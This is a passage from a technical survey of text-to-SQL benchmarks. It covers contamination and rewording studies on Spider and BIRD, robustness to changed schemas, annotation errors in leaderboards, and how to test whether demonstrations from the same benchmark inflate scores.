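The weighted average falls only from about 55.3% to 53.2%. The last row has too few questions to tell us much, and the other rows have wide margins of error, but there is clearly no loss on the scale of Spider's.

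### Accuracy and distance from the original wording

In 2026, some of the same researchers proposed an explanation for the difference between Spider and BIRD. Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, argue that models have seen the older benchmark during training and partly remember it. If so, accuracy should fall steadily as a question moves away from the remembered wording. They tested this in four steps:

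1. GPT-5 receives the schema and the reference query of a test item and writes ten new questions for it.
2. A program parses each question into a tree that shows which words depend on which. It then counts how many nodes it has to insert, delete or replace to turn the original's tree into the new one. This count is the tree edit distance. Between "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?", for example, "how many singers" stays the same, "have" becomes "recorded", and "in the database" is an insertion.
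3. The program ranks the ten questions from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (furthest away), and discards those whose meaning seems too different.
4. A model answers the original questions and the new ones. For each rank, the program subtracts accuracy on the originals from accuracy on the reworded versions of the same questions.

To summarise the trend, Safarzadeh and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ranks:

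τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Here n is the number of ranks, n_c is the number of pairs in which the more distant rank has the better result, and n_d is the number in which it has the worse result. Ten ranks form 45 pairs, so GPT-4o mini's τ of −0.91 on Spider means the more distant wording did worse in 43 pairs and better in two. The measure ignores the size of the differences, so a model that lost a tenth of a point from each rank to the next would have a τ of −1.

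The team tested six models, including LLaMA3.1-405B and OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper again mentions no demonstrations. In the conversational benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL, the program reworded only the last question of each conversation.

| Benchmark | Release | Average τ | Change in accuracy with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | Falls from rank 1, by more than 10 points at ranks 8 to 10 |
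| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | Steady or slightly better at first, falls from rank 4 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | Slightly better at first, falls from about rank 6 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | Stays close to zero |

### Contamination and its rivals

Contamination can distort any comparison between benchmarks. If a model has memorized Spider but not KaggleDBQA, its score will drop from one to the other whatever the prompt contains, and a tester might wrongly blame the demonstrations. The same-source advantage is less affected because it compares two prompts on the same questions, so the model's prior exposure to those questions is the same for both. Contamination would distort it only if demonstrations from a benchmark also helped the model recall that benchmark's answers.

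Safarzadeh and colleagues mainly argue that a general weakness with unusual wording should lower scores on every benchmark. BIRD has the most complex queries of the four benchmarks but the smallest losses. They also ruled out some simpler causes. The distant questions are only slightly longer than the close ones, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell with distance among questions that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. When LLaMA-4 Maverick wrote the questions instead of GPT-5, three models again did worse on the more distant Spider questions, although their losses at rank 10 were only 6 to 8 points.

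However, the link with age rests on little data. SParC and CoSQL come from largely the same group as Spider and use its databases, so the comparison is between one family of benchmarks and BIRD. The two differ in many ways besides age, as Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. All six models also came out more than a year after BIRD, so their training data could include it too. According to the paper, a model that has memorized a benchmark should be unusually stable on close rewordings. The results on SParC and CoSQL fit this, but on Spider every model lost accuracy from the first rank.

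Some of the accuracy loss comes from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. One Spider item asks for "all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from". The reworded version at rank 8 asks how many countries there are. The tested model correctly wrote a query that counts them, but the scorer rejected it because the reference query lists them. Human judges checked 300 pairs from Spider and found that over 85% kept their meaning. If the other 15% or so turned every right answer into a wrong one, a model with 77% accuracy could lose about 11 points from that alone.

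Still, the judges found no more questions whose meaning had changed at rank 10 than at rank 1, so changes in meaning explain the size of the loss better than they explain why the loss grows with distance. With only 100 pairs at each rank, the judges could have missed an increase of up to about 10 percentage points.

Rewording BIRD questions from the reference query can make them easier. One original question asks about schools "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District", which the database stores as the code 52 in the column `DOC`. All nine rewordings shown mention the code 52. BIRD's hints may already supply the code, but the rewordings put it in the part of the question it applies to. Spider's questions mostly name their columns and values already, so rewording them this way simplifies them less.

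The same method hides mistakes in BIRD, because a new question written from a reference query will match that query even if the original question didn't. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports that re-evaluating 16 systems on BIRD after a study of its errors changed their scores by −7% to +31% in relative terms. Another BIRD question in the SPENCE paper asks about "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County, and none of its ten rewordings mentions that kind of school. Either GPT-5 dropped the condition or the reference query never had it.

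BIRD's lower starting score may matter most of all, because it leaves fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct. Suppose that rewording spoils 18.7% of LLaMA3.3-70B's right answers and corrects 18.4% of its wrong ones, on both benchmarks alike. With the starting scores from the 2025 study, the model would lose

- on Spider: 0.187 × 77.1 − 0.184 × 22.9 = 10.2 points
- on BIRD: 0.187 × 55.3 − 0.184 × 44.7 = 2.1 points

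These drops match the ones the study observed. Some pair of rates will fit nearly any two numbers, so the match doesn't prove that this is what happened. But it shows that a model may react to rewording in the same way on both benchmarks and still appear far more robust on BIRD. A count of how many wrong answers became right would show whether this happened. The starting score explains the flat trend across ranks less well. If more distant wordings spoil more answers, they should lower BIRD's scores too, though less steeply.

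Contamination is a plausible contributor, but the experiment can't separate it from these other causes. New databases offer a more direct test. Ranaldi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5's results on Spider and on Termite, a new dataset that the model had presumably not seen. According to Safarzadeh and colleagues, who mention no demonstrations in their summary of the study, accuracy was much lower on Termite. It also dropped sharply when Ranaldi and colleagues disrupted the links between tables. In a further test, they measured how much of the databases' schemas and contents the model had memorised.

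However, Termite may simply be harder than Spider. The memorisation test is stronger evidence because it checks for contamination directly. But a model can remember a database without remembering the answers to questions about it, and knowing Spider's schemas helps little when the prompt already contains them.

### Newer models

Rewording still lowers the scores of current models. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, altered 200 Spider questions in nine ways and tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models without demonstrations. The models handled several of the changes well. Their scores fell most when the question contained random typing errors, when it was in Chinese, and when GPT-5.2 had translated it into Chinese and back. The round-trip translation is the closest of these to ordinary rewording. GPT-5.2 doesn't see the reference query when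 translating, so it can't copy column names from it into the question, but it can still change the question's meaning.

Tu and colleagues also tested agents on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a much harder benchmark based on business databases. Changes of language and grammar did more harm there than typing errors, possibly because an agent can check a misspelt name against the database, whereas a misunderstood question produces a query that runs without an error. Tu and colleagues caution that the two tests used different benchmarks as well as different systems, so the agents may not be the only reason for the contrast.

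Rewording a question may change the structure of the SQL a model writes even when accuracy holds up. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer 200 Spider questions ten times, then did the same with hand-checked rewordings. They recorded the most frequent query structure for each wording. At least one rewording changed that structure for 90% of the questions with GPT-5-mini and for 19.5% with Gemini 3 Pro. The main experiments apparently used no few-shot examples.

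These changes aren't necessarily errors. To count singers, a model may write `COUNT(*)` for one wording and `COUNT(Singer_ID)` for another, and both return the right number. Some of the changes are also due to chance. GPT-5-mini varied its structure even when the question stayed the same, so the most common structure would sometimes have differed between two batches of ten answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen. Their accuracy scores on samples from Spider-Syn and Dr.Spider are best disregarded, because GPT-5-mini scored 74% on Spider but 23% and 12% on these samples. Those drops are far larger than other studies found, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

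In the same study, the seven models answered 64% to 84% of Spider's original questions correctly, but on average only 20% to 39% of their queries had the same structure as the reference query. This comparison is stricter than Spider's exact accuracy, and some queries failed to parse. Even so, models given no examples evidently write SQL differently from Spider's annotators, and Spider demonstrations would probably bring them closer to the annotators' habits. The models would then also look more consistent across wordings, without necessarily giving users more correct answers.

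Fine-tuned systems have improved more in accuracy than in robustness. *VCoT-SQL*, a paper from November 2026, reports results for recent models on all 17 of Dr.Spider's test sets, which change databases and queries as well as questions. Its best model fell 8.8 points, from 87.1% to 78.3%. In the original Dr.Spider study, PICARD fell 10.7 points, from 76.6% to 65.9%. Changes to the questions lowered the newer models' accuracy less than changes to the databases did.

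## Changed schemas in text-to-SQL

Two designers may divide the same data into different tables, so the correct SQL for a question differs too. Language models often answer the same question differently when only the tables change, even with no demonstrations in the prompt. So when a system does worse on a new database, its demonstrations may not be the cause.

### One design, ten schemas

In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande start from a conceptual design, which lists the kinds of things a database describes and how they are related but doesn't yet arrange them in tables. Their main example is a social media platform. Some accounts belong to creators, some of whom are streamers, and others belong to consumers, some of whom are subscribers. Content is either live, such as live streams, or recorded, such as clips.

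To turn this into a schema, a designer has to make choices such as these:

| What to store | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of account | A single table with a column for the type | A table for each type |
| The video qualities of a clip | A list inside the clip's row | A separate table with one row per quality |
| Who produced a piece of content | A column in the content table | A separate table that links content to creators |

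If each type has its own table, the streamer table can either repeat the general account details or leave them in the account table, so that a query needs a join to fetch them. Kanchinadam and colleagues combined such choices into ten schemas and filled them all with the same generated data, so every question should have the same answer on each schema.

One of their questions is "Who are the 50 streamers that have hosted the most live streams?" If live streams have their own table, the query is roughly:

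```
SELECT host_id FROM live_streams
GROUP BY host_id ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 50
```

Another schema keeps all live content in one table, so the query needs a condition on the type:

```
SELECT host_id FROM live_content WHERE type = 'LiveStream'
GROUP BY host_id ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 50
```

Gemini failed to exclude the other live content, which has no host, so its most active "streamer" was an empty value with 2,000 live streams. Another question was about all creators, but the schema had no separate table for them. The model's query used the table of streamers instead and returned 1,480 rows rather than 2,843.

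### How often the answers agreed

Kanchinadam and colleagues gave four models the table definitions and 15 questions, without demonstrations. They then repeated the test with 15 questions about a retail company. Ten schemas form 45 pairs, and the table shows the share of pairs on which a model's queries returned the same result.

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
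| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| ChatGPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail test had clearer questions and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the higher rates could come from either.

A single odd answer lowers the agreement between pairs considerably. If a model gives the same answer on nine schemas and a different one on the tenth, the odd answer disagrees with the other nine, so only 36 of the 45 pairs agree, or 80%. Gemini's rate on the social media data therefore corresponds to roughly one odd answer per question. If the odd answers also differ from each other, ChatGPT's rate corresponds to about three per question and DeepSeek's to about four.

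Some of the disagreement has causes other than the schema. One question, about how many clips were derived from each live stream, doesn't specify whether to list streams that have none. Claude listed them on one schema and omitted them on another, and a user might accept either answer. Random variation may also play a part, since Kanchinadam and colleagues don't appear to have asked any question twice on the same schema. For example, DeepSeek answered one question correctly on one schema and wrongly on another, although the relevant tables had the same structure in both.

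The study also had no reference answers, so it measured consistency rather than correctness. A model that made the same mistake on all ten schemas would score 100%. Two queries with different meanings can also return the same result by chance, so Kanchinadam and colleagues regard their rates as a best case.

A second test on the retail database included the conceptual design in the prompt. Disagreement fell from an average of 28% across the four models to about 10% overall. But the new prompt also explained how each schema implemented the design, for instance that one table held several types. It is unclear which addition helped more, and few companies have either kind of document at hand.

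### Changing BIRD's schemas

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoSchema*, did have reference queries, so they could measure correctness. They took questions from BIRD and changed the schemas in ten ways, by adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging columns or tables. In a hospital database, for example, they split a patient's birthday into year, month and day, and the table of laboratory results into three tables. They kept the questions the same and revised the reference queries where necessary.

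The table shows execution accuracy in per cent for some of these changes. The team fine-tuned Code Llama twice, once on BIRD alone and once on BIRD and changed versions of its schemas. They used GPT-4 without fine-tuning. None of the prompts contained demonstrations.

| Schema | Code Llama, trained on BIRD | Code Llama, also trained on changed schemas | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 57 | 47 |
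| Renamed columns | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Split columns | 41 | 62 | 46 |
| Added tables | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Split tables | 38 | 46 | 47 |
| Merged tables | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Changes to tables generally lowered scores more than changes to columns did. Splitting tables lowered the BIRD-trained Code Llama's score by 20 points and adding irrelevant tables lowered it by 18, while GPT-4's score hardly changed.

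The test questions differ between these comparisons because not every change suits every question. The original schemas had 1,068 questions, merged tables had 569, and split columns had 37. GPT-4's scores stayed steady, so the selected questions were probably not much harder, and most of Code Llama's losses probably come from the changed schemas.

Adding tables hurt performance because the model's training prompts had contained only the tables that each question needed, so it had learned to join every table in the prompt. This is a single-source effect, but it comes from fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues included irrelevant tables in the training prompts, the model again picked the right tables in this test, although it did worse on the other changes.

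Training on all the changes together worked better, raising average accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the four open models in the study. On the original schemas, three of the models lost little or no accuracy, and the fourth lost 4 points. However, the training and test schemas had the same kinds of changes, so the gain may not extend to other ways of reorganising a database.

### Football results and research papers

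*Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) found that the schema had almost no effect for large models. The researchers built a database of World Cup football and collected about 6,000 questions from its users. They wrote reference queries for 400 of the questions on three versions of the schema, and kept 100 of those questions for testing.

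The first version stores each match once, with a home team and an away team. Someone who asks about the score between Germany and Brazil rarely knows which was the home team, so the query has to check both arrangements. The second version moves the two teams into separate linking tables, which makes many queries longer. The third version stores each match twice, once from each team's side, so a query can look for Germany as the team and Brazil as the opponent.

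Here is GPT-3.5's execution accuracy, with demonstrations drawn at random from the other 300 questions about the database:

| Demonstrations | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 41% | 37% | 38.5% |
| 30 | 37% | 37.5% | 37% |

With 100 test questions, the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. Ten demonstrations produce a much larger gain, of 12 to 18 points. Two smaller systems that received information about the links between tables scored 3 and 5 points higher on the third version after fine-tuning.

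Fürst and colleagues conclude that large models are robust to these changes. Their averages are compatible with the low agreement rates in the social media study, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change. A model that scores 40% on two schemas may answer the same questions correctly on both, or different ones on each. They also designed the later versions in response to users' questions, and they acknowledge that a single database is weak support for a general conclusion.

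*Exploring Database Normalization Effects on SQL Generation* (Kohita, 2025) found much larger differences in accuracy. Normalisation means dividing data into tables so that each fact is stored only once. Kohita tested eight models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families on schemas with different degrees of normalisation, with no demonstrations and with five. On invented data about flights, libraries and university classes, average accuracy without demonstrations was 98% when all the data was in one table and 56% when it was split into three. With demonstrations, average accuracy was almost 100% with one table and 91% with three.

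Part of the loss seems to come from a convention in the reference queries, which use outer joins to keep records that have no match in another table and fill the gaps with empty values. The models tended to use inner joins, which drop those records. A demonstration shows which result the user wants when the question doesn't make it clear.

On real data about research papers, the pattern reversed. The least normalised schema had the lowest accuracy, because it repeated papers across several rows and the models often counted rows instead of distinct papers. Without demonstrations, average accuracy was 45% on this schema and 72% on a moderately normalised one. Five demonstrations raised these scores only to 53% and 74%. Kohita suggests that the real questions were too varied for five examples to cover. What users ask evidently determines whether more or fewer tables make SQL easier to write.

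### Why new test databases do not reveal the weakness

Spider's test databases are new to the model, but each question comes with only one schema. A model can therefore succeed by guessing the structure of the query from the wording of the question and using the schema only to fill in the names, without working out how the database is organised.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL*, trained a model to predict, from the question alone, which SQL keywords, calculations and nested queries the reference query contains. It got all of them right for 86.1% of Spider's development questions. A model that also saw the schema reached 87.3%, so the schema helped very little with this part of the task.

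To answer "How many singers are there?" on a typical Spider database, a query counts the rows in a table of singers. Another designer might keep all performers in a table of people, with "singer" as a value in the `identity` column. The query would then need a condition that the question's wording doesn't suggest. Li and colleagues sampled 100 Spider training examples and found none in which the thing asked for was stored only as a value.

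The team then reorganised Spider's development databases in this and similar ways, without changing the questions. The exact accuracy of RAT-SQL, the older parser that Lee and colleagues tested on KaggleDBQA, fell from 69.8% to 44.7%. When the team changed only parts of the schema that the query didn't use, accuracy was 67.7%. The parser therefore failed mainly when the new schema required a different query from the one that the wording suggested, rather than because the tables were unfamiliar.

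Some of the 25-point drop may come from faulty references, because nearly 10% of the automatically altered databases and queries did not return the original results. One of the team later withdrew this preprint, but the published version, *Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL*, also reports a significant drop.

All the parsers in this experiment were trained on Spider's training set, and none received demonstrations. Current models may rely less on the question's wording, but Gemini's missing condition on live streams is a similar mistake. To detect such mistakes reliably, a tester needs at least two schemas for the same question. More databases with one schema each would add new names, but a model could still score well by guessing the query's structure from the question.

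### Do demonstrations make the losses larger?

Three of the studies tested models on changed schemas both with and without demonstrations. If the demonstrations caused the losses, the losses should be larger when the prompt includes them.

| Test | Change of schema | Loss without demonstrations | Loss with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohita, invented data | One table to three | 42 points | 9 points |
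| Kohita, research papers | Moderately to least normalised | 27 points | 21 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Original BIRD to the average of nine changes | 4 points | 0 points |
| Fürst and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | First to third version | 4 points | 0 to 2.5 points |

In every row, the loss was smaller with demonstrations. The last two rows are weak evidence because their differences could be due to chance. The GPT-4 figures come from a separate test in which people judged a sample of up to 200 answers for each change. With three demonstrations, GPT-4's score on the original schemas fell from 62% to 58%, while its average on the changed schemas stayed at 58%. The loss disappeared only because GPT-4 did worse on the original schemas.

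The losses without demonstrations limit how much of a drop a tester can attribute to single-source examples. Suppose a system with Spider demonstrations loses 30 points on a company's database, and the same model without demonstrations loses 25. At most 5 points of the drop are due to the demonstrations helping less, or doing harm, on the new database. A tester who had only the first figure might attribute all 30 points to examples from the wrong benchmark.

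But the demonstrations in these studies generally matched the schema in the test. Fürst and colleagues drew them from questions about the same database, and Zhang and colleagues used examples with changed schemas. Kohita's demonstrations apparently also showed the right joins for the tested schema. Examples that describe an older schema could well increase the losses, as the old column names in the chart experiments suggest. None of the studies combined a changed schema with demonstrations from another benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether examples from the same benchmark reduce the losses from such changes.

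## Leading text-to-SQL systems that take their examples from BIRD

Some developers show a model examples retrieved from BIRD's training set. Others fine-tune a model or have one generate examples about the test database. In Google's experiments, retrieved training examples raised scores on BIRD by less than two percentage points.

### How the leaders adapt to BIRD

| System | Accuracy on BIRD | What it learns from |
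|---|---|---|
| Google's long-context system, 2024 | 67.4 | Invented examples about the test database |
| XiYan-SQL, 2024 | 73.3 | Fine-tuning |
| CHASE-SQL, 2024 | 74.5 | Invented examples and a fine-tuned model that picks the best query |
| Fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 76.1 | Fine-tuning on BIRD's training set |
| Gemini-SQL2, 2026 | 80.0 | Not published |

The first three scores are for the development set and come from *Is Long Context All You Need?*, in which Chung, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) present their long-context system. The system gives Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole schema, many sample values and up to hundreds of examples. CHASE-SQL uses it as one of its three query generators.

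*A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025) describes a fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's team entered it in a BIRD track that restricts retrieval, so retrieved examples can't explain its score. But the model could still have learned patterns specific to BIRD from its fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the team removed training queries that failed or returned nothing, and used language models to remove those that didn't answer the question they were paired with.

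Gemini-SQL2 is the newest leader. The Decoder reports in *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* that GPT-5.5 scores about 72.8% on BIRD and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Google has not released a paper, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lead comes from adapting the system to BIRD.

### What more training examples did

Chung and colleagues varied the number of retrieved examples, choosing those whose questions were most similar to the test question. BIRD's training and development sets have different databases, so the examples used on BIRD were same-benchmark demonstrations. On KaggleDBQA, the examples came from the questions set aside for each test database, so many were same-database demonstrations.

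| Examples in the prompt | BIRD | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 20 | 62.7 | 79.5 |
| 50 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 65.9 |

The 79.5 is probably an error, because the reported score was slightly lower, at 78.9, when the team added the correct answer to the same 20 examples. KaggleDBQA has fewer than 100 reserved questions, so the team must have used all of them for the last row.

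On BIRD, five examples added 1.6 points and a hundred added 0.9. The score without examples varied between 61.6 and 62.3 across the study's experiments, so part of these small gains may be due to chance.

Chung and colleagues did not try examples from another benchmark, such as Spider. The same-source advantage was probably 1.6 points at most, since it could be larger only if Spider examples would have made Gemini do worse than no examples.

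The gain may be small partly because the prompts already contained BIRD's hints. In a separate experiment, hints raised accuracy from 43.9% to 60.2%, more than any other addition. A hint may give the exact formula for a percentage or the code that marks a school as non-chartered. The benchmark's creators supply hints for the test questions themselves, so a hint can reveal a convention that a demonstration would otherwise have to show. Few users could write such hints, so a BIRD score can overstate a system's usefulness even if the demonstrations add nothing.

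Same-database examples also seem to matter less for Gemini than they did for Codex. They raised Codex's accuracy on KaggleDBQA by 45 points and Gemini's by about 8, excluding the odd result. Without examples, Gemini scored 57.8%, which is higher than Codex scored with the best Spider examples. But Gemini's prompt included many sample values, which can show what a column means.

Chung and colleagues also put the test question and its reference query among the examples. Accuracy on BIRD rose to about 79%, whether the prompt contained no other examples or a hundred. The leaked answer therefore added about 17 points, roughly ten times the gain from the best set of ordinary training examples. Gemini still got 21% of the questions wrong. It may have rejected some reference queries because they looked wrong, and many of BIRD's reference queries are wrong.

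### Invented examples

The model invents examples by reading the schema of the test database and a list of columns that are probably relevant, then writing questions and matching queries. Chung and colleagues had it use SQL features that are common in the target benchmark, without looking at the test questions. The resulting examples, like ODIS's machine-made ones, combine the test database with the kinds of queries typical of a benchmark.

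On BIRD, invented examples worked clearly better than retrieved ones when the team compared the two directly. In the complete system, which also runs its queries and corrects them, they added only 1.1 points. The gains on other benchmarks were similar or smaller:

- Spider: 0.8 points.
- KaggleDBQA: 0.6 points, or one question out of 185.
- BEAVER, a benchmark built on a company-style data warehouse: none. It has 105 tables per database and more than four joins per query on average, while the invented queries are usually simple.

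The BEAVER test had only 48 questions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

### Shared habits and shared mistakes

As on Spider, examples can teach a model which column the annotators expect. One BIRD question asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix, without specifying whether to return the driver's name or id. The reference query returns the id.

Duplicates are another case. Suppose someone asks how many teachers at the college give a course, and the reference query is:

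```
SELECT COUNT(taught_by) FROM Course
```

This counts a teacher with three courses three times. The correct query would use `COUNT(DISTINCT taught_by)`, but a scorer that uses the faulty reference would reject it whenever a teacher teaches more than one course. A model that had learned the annotators' mistake from examples would pass.

*Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports a real instance of this in a sample of 100 BIRD questions. On four of them, the annotators and OpenSearch-SQL, which puts examples in the prompt, both left out a necessary `DISTINCT`. CHESS, which generates its queries without examples, answered all four correctly, but BIRD's scorer marked its answers wrong. Both systems ran on versions of GPT-4o.

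The contrast suggests that OpenSearch-SQL's mistake comes from its examples, but the two systems also differ in other ways. For example, CHESS generates tests to choose between candidate queries. Nobody appears to have run OpenSearch-SQL without its examples to see whether the mistake disappears.

Many of BIRD's recurring mistakes are so specific that a model could learn them only from examples about the same databases, not from the training set. For six questions about an online forum, the reference queries confuse the owner of a post with the people who edited it. For five questions about Californian schools, they omit the condition that separates schools from school districts.

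Hints can also pass on mistakes. One hint equates "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The reference agrees with the hint, so a system that correctly excludes kindergarten may be marked wrong.

### What happened when researchers corrected the answers

Jin and colleagues found problems in 263 (52.8%) of the 498 questions they checked from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the development set. An AI agent ran queries to test each annotation, and SQL experts made the final decisions. The most common problem, with 152 cases, was a reference query based on a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. Another 78 questions were ambiguous.

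The team then corrected the random sample of 100 development questions, 48 of which needed changes. They first tested five leading systems on the corrected sample. They later tested all 16 open-source systems they could run, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. The corrections changed the systems' accuracy by −4 to +19 points and their ranks by up to nine places.

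The ranks somewhat exaggerate the differences because many scores were close. A system called GSR gained 2 points but fell from fourth to thirteenth because others gained more. With 100 questions, the change for a typical system has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the larger gains are clearly not due to chance.

No study links these changes to where the systems' examples came from. However, Jin and colleagues list which systems use examples when generating queries, and we can average the reported changes by type:

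| Type of system | Number | All errors corrected | Only the reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no fine-tuning | 9 | +9.8 | +8.4 |
| No examples, no fine-tuning | 3 | +11.3 | +12.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no examples | 4 | +2.0 | +3.5 |

The last column is more informative because the systems received the same questions and hints as before and only the marking changed. If the systems that use examples had picked up BIRD's mistakes from them, they should have gained less from the corrections than the other systems. They did gain less, but the evidence is weak because there are only three other systems. "Examples" here means examples of any kind, including fixed sets that a developer wrote by hand.

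The fine-tuned systems gained least, which fits the idea that training on a benchmark passes on its errors more strongly than prompting does. But most of these systems use smaller models, which are also less likely to find a correct answer where the annotators got it wrong.

BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that data engineers and database students were 92.96% accurate, which is puzzling because about half of the audited questions have problems. Either many of the problems don't affect the result, or these people shared the annotators' habits.

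### The same systems on scientific databases

If BIRD's examples greatly inflated the scores of systems that use examples, their scores should fall more than those of other systems on a different benchmark. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues tested ten systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both BIRD and ScienceBenchmark, which has 299 test questions on three specialised databases. They kept each system's original prompts and used the same two language models throughout.

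The table shows the average loss in accuracy for eight of the systems, based on the first query each one wrote. It leaves out C3-SQL, whose score on BIRD was unusually low, and one version of CHESS, whose GPT-4o mini results are identical on both benchmarks and so probably contain a copying error.

| Systems | Loss with DeepSeek-V3 | Loss with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Four with examples | 7.6 points | 14.0 points |
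| Four without examples | 9.7 points | 11.1 points |

Compared with the systems without examples, those with examples lost fewer points with one model and more with the other, so the results show no consistent harm from examples. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With GPT-4o mini, E-SQL, which uses examples, had the highest score on BIRD (58.0%) and the lowest on ScienceBenchmark (38.8%), a drop of 19.2 points. With DeepSeek-V3, it dropped only 3 points.

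The comparison shows that a high rank on BIRD is a poor guide to which system will work best on other databases, though it doesn't isolate the advantage of taking examples from the same benchmark as the test questions. Hou and colleagues recommend testing the candidate systems on the target database with the intended model.

### Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0, the benchmark on which Tu and colleagues tested agents, has 632 tasks based on business data from sources such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. The reference queries are often more than 100 lines long. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Spider 2.0* and reported that an agent based on o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with scores of 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

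The low score says little about demonstrations, because the tasks also differed from the older benchmarks in length, database size and SQL dialect.

Scores have since risen quickly on Spider 2.0-Snow, a track of the benchmark with 547 tasks, all on the data platform Snowflake. *APEX-SQL* (2026) lists the o1-preview agent at 23.8% on this track. By May 2026, Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro had reached 96.7% and Native mini 96.5%, according to the leaderboard snapshot in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026). These scores aren't directly comparable with the 21.3%, which covers the original set of 632 tasks.

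Part of the increase may come from changes in scoring. Each task originally had one reference query, but many turned out to have several valid answers, and the maintainers have been updating the evaluation to accept them (*Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, 2026). Their project page, *Spider 2.0*, also announced a repair of the scoring program in October 2025.

Before that repair, Jin and colleagues had found problems in 76 of the 121 tasks with public reference queries (62.8%). In seven of them, a system had to strip quotation marks from its output to pass, a rule it couldn't infer from the question or the database. Its developers could learn the rule from the public reference queries, so a score near 97% may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark.

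A newer benchmark suggests that success on Spider 2.0 doesn't fully carry over to other business data. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture* includes this benchmark, which is built on the nested schemas of the software company DevRev. Three agents that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 27% to 37% on it. The paper attributes the gap to the nested schemas, but the two benchmarks also measure accuracy differently, and the agents' developers had optimised them for Spider 2.0.

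### Can agents do without demonstrations?

An agent can look up which values a column contains, run a draft query and revise it if the result looks wrong. This gives it some of the information that same-database demonstrations would otherwise supply. Chung and colleagues measured both kinds of help by adding them to their system one after another. These are the gains on BIRD in percentage points:

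| Addition | Simple questions | Moderate questions | Challenging questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the query and correcting it | +2.9 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Showing more column values after an empty result | +0.1 | +1.3 | +2.8 |
| Invented examples | +1.2 | +1.5 | −1.4 |

Checking against the database helped with challenging questions, while examples helped only with the easier ones. The order may have affected this result, since the examples came last and had fewer errors left to fix. But removing either part from the finished system gave similar results on BEAVER. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points, or four questions out of 48, without the extra column values and stayed the same without the examples.

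Agents may still need other preparation. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.2% on Spider 2.0-Snow for an agent that relies on a semantic layer, a curated description of each database and its terms. *ProSPy* (2026), an agent that profiles the data itself, reached 60.5% on the same track. The two agents used different models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the semantic layer.

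A semantic layer serves much the same purpose as same-database demonstrations and raises the same problem for testers. Someone who writes one for a public benchmark may include the benchmark's conventions along with facts about the data. The score would then depend on that preparation even though the prompt contained no worked examples.

A system also can't learn how the annotators chose to answer by inspecting the database. One BIRD question asks what percentage of game cards without a power value are available in French. The reference query counts each card once for every language it appears in and returns 13%. The AI agent that Jin and colleagues used for their audit ran six queries, noticed the repeated rows and arrived at 48%. BIRD would mark a text-to-SQL agent wrong for working this carefully, even though it would give the user the right answer.

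## How to test whether a score depends on where the examples came from

A tester can measure the same-source advantage with two benchmarks and a few extra runs of the model. None of the few-shot studies described above included all of these runs.

### The crossed design

Each benchmark has to supply test questions and a separate example pool on other databases. Spider and BIRD would make a suitable pair, since both have large training sets. The model answers each set of test questions under four conditions: without demonstrations, with demonstrations from each of the two pools, and with demonstrations about the test database itself. The accuracies below are invented, as are the benchmarks X and Y:

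| Demonstrations in the prompt (invented results) | Questions from X | Questions from Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 55 |
| 10 from X, other databases | 80 | 58 |
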